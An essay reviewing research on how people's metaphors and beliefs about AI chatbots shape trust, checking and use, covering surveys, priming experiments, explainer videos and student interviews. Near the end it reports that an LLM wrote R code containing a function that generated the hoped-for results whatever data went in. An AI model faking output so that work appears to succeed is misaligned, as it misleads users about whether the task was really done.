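In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and why they chose it. They recruited 12,933 people online between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 a month, with no data for four of the months. Each month's sample closely resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. After discarding invalid answers, including 276 that appeared to be written with ChatGPT, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20. The table shows the most common groups and a few rarer ones.

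| Metaphor | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Library or encyclopedia | 5% | Fell |
| Genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% | No clear change |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
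| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

Few people offered a genie as a comparison, or a fortune-teller, the closest match to an oracle. But the expectation that AI will have the answer, which underlies the oracle model, is more common than the word. One participant compared AI to a professor who always has the answer, and people who call it a "search engine" or "library" may also expect it to have the answer.

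Cheng and colleagues used a language model to measure how human each metaphor made AI sound. A metaphor such as "teacher" counted as human-like if the model assigned a higher probability to "He is a teacher" or "She is a teacher" than to "It is a teacher". They scored each metaphor's warmth and competence by how close its wording was to lists of warm, cold, competent and incompetent words. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. The warmth scores are rough. The paper's examples of warm metaphors include "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief", while "Like an imaginary friend" scored as cold.

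The researchers then tested how well all this predicted trust in AI and willingness to use it. They measured this by variance explained, the share of the differences between people that a set of facts accounts for.

| Information added at each step | Extra variance in trust | Extra variance in willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Date, age, gender, ethnicity and frequency of AI use | 12% | 10% |
| Which of the 20 metaphors the person gave | 3% | 2% |
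| Scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence | 6% | 5% |

The paper describes the metaphors and scores as strong predictors, and calculates that adding them to background and use increases the explained variance in trust by 75%, from 12% to 21%. How often people used AI was still the best single predictor of both attitudes.

An extra 3% sounds negligible, but variance explained is a poor guide to how much a metaphor matters to the people who hold it. If a share p of people hold a metaphor and their trust is d standard deviations higher than everyone else's, the metaphor explains about

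p × (1 − p) × d²

of the variance. With p = 10% and d = 0.5, a fairly large difference, the result is only 2.3%. Errors in sorting the metaphors would lower the figure further. The survey is therefore compatible with metaphors that have a moderate effect on trust.

The correlation between human-like metaphors and trust could exist even if the metaphors had no effect. Someone who has had good experiences with a chatbot may come to trust it and call it a friend for that reason. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show what causes what. One of their results suggests that other factors are involved. Across the whole sample, human-like metaphors went with slightly higher trust, but women gave more of these metaphors than men and trusted AI less. The survey also asked people about their willingness to use AI in future but did not observe anyone using it.

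### One chatbot, three stories about its motives

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, changed people's beliefs directly. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 participants each talked for about half an hour with a chatbot that offered mental health support, to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers first told one randomly chosen group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it would try to deceive them. In each group, half the participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3 and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

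Participants who were told that their chatbot was caring rated its mental health advice higher, although the stories did not change the chatbots. Of those told that their chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 79% of those told it was neutral and 44% of those told it was malicious.

Ratings like these are weak evidence of a changed mental model, because someone who is told that a chatbot is caring and rates it half an hour later may give the answer the researchers seemed to want. The conversations are harder to explain this way. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive too, while the opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative. The gap between the two groups widened as the conversations went on.

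Such a loop could arise because a chatbot's replies depend on the text in its context window. Suppose the chatbot asks two people about their families. One believes the chatbot cares and writes, "Thanks for asking. My sister has been ill." The other suspects a trick and writes, "Why do you want to know?" The chatbot is likely to continue the first conversation in a friendly tone and the second in a guarded one, so each person sees behavior that fits what they already believed. The effects were greater with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, as we would expect from this account, although GPT-3 was also more convincing in other ways.

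A belief that helps produce its own evidence is hard to correct by experience. Someone who suspects that a chatbot is cold, and so writes to it coldly, may get cold replies and never see one that contradicts her belief. By contrast, the student who thought a chatbot looked up quotations could discover that the line by Balzac was not in the novel.

The size of a suspicious belief's effect is harder to judge, because most of the people who heard the suspicious story rejected it. Suppose, for illustration, that the average rating in the group that heard it was 0.44 points lower than in the neutral group. If the story affected only the 44% who believed it, it must have lowered their ratings by an average of 1 point (0.44 ÷ 0.44). But Liu, one of the two lead authors, suggested that the story may have made even people who rejected it more suspicious. In that case the effect on believers was smaller.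 Comparing believers with disbelievers would not settle the matter, because the researchers could randomly assign only the story, not whether people believed it.

The experiment shows that a description can change how people talk to a chatbot and judge it. According to MIT News, the researchers worry that a flattering description could lead people to follow incorrect advice. But the outcomes it describes are ratings and the tone of conversations, which don't show whether anyone acted on the advice or checked it first.

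### Machines, tools and companions

People usually learn about AI from less blunt messages than "this chatbot will try to deceive you". Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos like those people might find online for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. Each video was under five minutes long and had the same narrator, similar graphics and the same explanation of how LLMs learn from data. The machine video described how an LLM predicts the next word. The tool video suggested uses, such as summarising a text, and gave tips. The companion video compared talking to an LLM with talking to a close friend who truly cares.

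The machine video uses Dennett's physical stance, explaining behaviour by tracing its causes, while the other two use his design and intentional stances.

In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without a background in computing to watch one of the three videos or no video. Participants then rated how capable LLMs are of 40 things, including remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("highly"). The researchers sorted these capacities into three kinds according to how their ratings varied together.

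| Kind of capacity | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. The average emotional rating was still close to the bottom of the scale, which means most viewers did not come away thinking that LLMs have feelings. Ratings after the machine and tool videos were about the same as without a video. All three videos, however, made people more confident in their ratings.

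The companion video made LLMs seem more human-like but did not make people trust them more. Average trust in LLM output was 4.31 out of 7 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between. In the metaphor survey, people who gave more human-like metaphors were also somewhat more trusting, but the video results count against the idea that seeing LLMs as human-like caused that trust. However, the tool video also taught viewers to use LLMs effectively, which may have raised their trust without changing their view of what an LLM is.

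The sample may not represent the public well. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that 441 of the 470 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and 309 were women. But Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025 and again found that the companion video raised the ratings. It is therefore fairly well established that a short description affects what people believe LLMs can do, at least for the few minutes after they have seen it.

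The second study also tested whether the videos changed what people did. Participants answered eight obscure two-choice questions with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta, whose answers the researchers had written in advance using GPT-4o. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. For example, Theta might say that it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then mention a complete ban on diving there.

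Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with rates from 74% to 77% across the four groups. The video changed people's beliefs about the mind of an LLM, but it made almost no difference to how often they went along with one.

The one exception was that agreement dropped more sharply for contradictory answers among participants who had seen the machine video. They agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% for participants overall, and the sharper drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Knowing that an LLM predicts words may have made them more likely to treat a contradiction as a sign that the answer was unreliable.

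This is useful caution, but it would not by itself have improved their scores. Suppose someone agrees with a share a of Theta's right answers and the same share of its wrong ones. Half of Theta's answers were right, so her own score is

½ × a + ½ × (1 − a) = ½,

whatever a is. To do better, she has to tell right answers from wrong ones, and participants could not. They agreed with 71% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, a difference that may be due to chance. A consistent falsehood, such as an invented court case in a well-argued brief, offers no contradiction to notice. Caution would help only if it led her to look the answer up.

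Using Theta also weakened the videos' effect. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities after the eight questions gave an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first. The tool group's average was also lower after the questions. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, so most products would probably disappoint people less. Still, a few minutes with an unreliable system offset much of a video's effect, and most users spend far more time with chatbots than with explanations of them.

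### Does understanding lead to better checking?

In an experiment by Rismani and colleagues, users checked AI output less carefully when they knew how the system worked. Many people hope for the opposite effect, and this experiment is the most direct test of that hope described here.

The researchers recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave them 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever a participant pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had altered it so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake. Before writing, half the participants had watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions.

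People learned from the longer video. For example, 79% of those who saw it knew that the software filters the model's suggestions before showing them, compared with 21% of the other group. But what they learned did not make them better at avoiding mistakes.

| Measure | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
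| Accepted suggestions with a mistake, per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ease of use (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.38 |

The grammar checker Grammarly also found more to correct in the second group's finished letters. The two groups asked for and accepted suggestions about equally often, and raters found no reliable difference in the relevance, flow or tone of their letters.

Rismani and colleagues offer overtrust as one plausible explanation, in that explaining how the assistant works may have made it seem competent, so people scrutinised it less. Even if so, they still scrutinised it quite a lot. Since 40% of the suggestions contained mistakes, about 40% of those accepted at random would have contained mistakes too, and in both groups the share was far smaller.

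The pilot study is a reason to doubt the result itself. It had eight participants and found the reverse. Mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the group that learned only how to use the assistant, and in 11% of those accepted by the group that learned how it works. The researchers used the size of this difference to decide how many participants the main study needed. With only eight people, one careless writer can produce a difference that large in either direction, so the pilot could not show which group would do better. If the pilot had four people in each group, adding them to the main study would shrink the gap in the first row of the table from 8 points to about 5.

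A sample of 48 is better, but still small. The groups differed by 0.67 standard deviations in the corrections in their finished letters, but with 24 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.25, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Two-thirds of the first group were also native English speakers, compared with only 42% of the second. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in accepted mistakes per word was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). The ease-of-use result was no longer significant after a correction for testing five such ratings.

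The longer video may also have affected the second group in a way unrelated to understanding, because it took five more minutes and may have left them less patient when they started writing. A fifth of that group did not answer "false" when asked whether the assistant works without AI, although they recognised it as AI in later interviews. The researchers suspect that they misread the question, perhaps partly because of the longer video. If so, they could also have missed a misspelt word while writing.

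An even more important limitation is that the explanation gave participants no reason to expect the mistakes they had to catch. LLMs rarely misspell words, so the researchers had to add the mistakes with a second request to the model. Even someone who understood LLMs well would have expected correct spelling. Telling participants that the software filters suggestions may have strengthened that expectation. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but participants could easily have assumed that it removed bad grammar too.

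The experiment therefore counts against the general claim that understanding a system makes people check it better. It is weaker evidence on whether people who understand why LLMs invent citations will check citations. To test that, researchers would need to teach one group how LLMs guess at rare facts, show a second group an equally long video about something else, and plant false citations in the assistant's suggestions.

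Other studies have found that people benefit from understanding how a system works. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only which buttons to press. The participants who best understood Kulesza's internet radio got more music they liked from it. The machine video made people less willing to accept contradictory answers.

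These results fit together if an explanation helps mainly when it lets the user predict the particular failure. A driver who knows that her cruise control cannot detect stationary cars has a reason to brake when she sees one. Knowing that a chatbot works by predicting words gives a user reason to distrust an answer that contradicts itself, but not to look for spelling mistakes. This is only an interpretation of a few very different studies, and the result of the writing experiment could be due to chance. Still, it suggests that a user would gain more from learning where a chatbot tends to fail than from learning how it works in general.

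### Switching between a thing and a person

The experiments give each participant one description, and the metaphor survey records one metaphor from each. But people may hold several mental models and switch between them within minutes. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students working at an American research university, 35 of whom used LLMs. In the interviews, 28 described an LLM as a thing, 25 treated it as something like a person, and 20 switched between the two.

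One student said the model could not be trusted because it was a "mathematical framework" that produces words from probabilities. The same student called it "he", thanked it, and felt bad about being rude when it misunderstood. Another, frustrated by repeated mistakes in some code, described pleading with the model to stop, then added that it wasn't human or conscious. A third compared it to a calculator when defending its use to an examining committee, which would have been less likely to accept the model if it had been described as a co-author.

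Viana and colleagues argue that students use these switches to cope with a system they don't trust but feel unable to give up. In their view, thinking of it as a thing keeps students' expectations realistic, while treating it as a person makes correcting it more bearable. But the paper also suggests that a user who treats a failure as the kind of mistake anyone could make may forgive it and go on relying on the system as before.

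The interviews support the first part of this better than the second. The students still noticed errors, as 35 of the 36 mentioned hallucinations and 31 checked answers against sources other than an LLM. So people can treat a model as a person and still check it. The claim about forgiveness draws on earlier research into how people excuse machines, and the interviews don't show that the students who switched checked less than the others. Interviews could not easily show this, because people don't always report accurately how often they check. The sample also leaves out nearly everyone who had found LLMs unbearable and stopped using them.

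Thinking of the system as a thing can also lead users to excuse errors. In Rapp's study, the experienced users who took a nonsensical reply for a malfunction had a more accurate view than the novices who found it uncanny. The experienced users carried on, which is sensible after a random glitch because another sample will probably be fine. But if the model lacks the relevant fact, it is likely to fail again, and dismissing the error as a glitch would be as misleading as excusing it because everyone makes mistakes.

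How people act after an error is a better sign of whether they have learned from it than what they call the system. One student in the interviews had let ChatGPT write code in R, a programming language for statistics, for so long that the student had forgotten basic steps. Then a graph stayed the same whatever data the student put in, because the model had added a function that generated the results the student hoped to see. The student went back to learning the operations from documentation and now uses the model only when other sources have failed.

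Another student stopped using LLMs to find research papers after getting too many that did not exist. The student had concluded that sorting the real papers from the fake ones would take at least as long as an ordinary search. That decision makes sense whether the student thinks of the model as a careless assistant or a faulty database.
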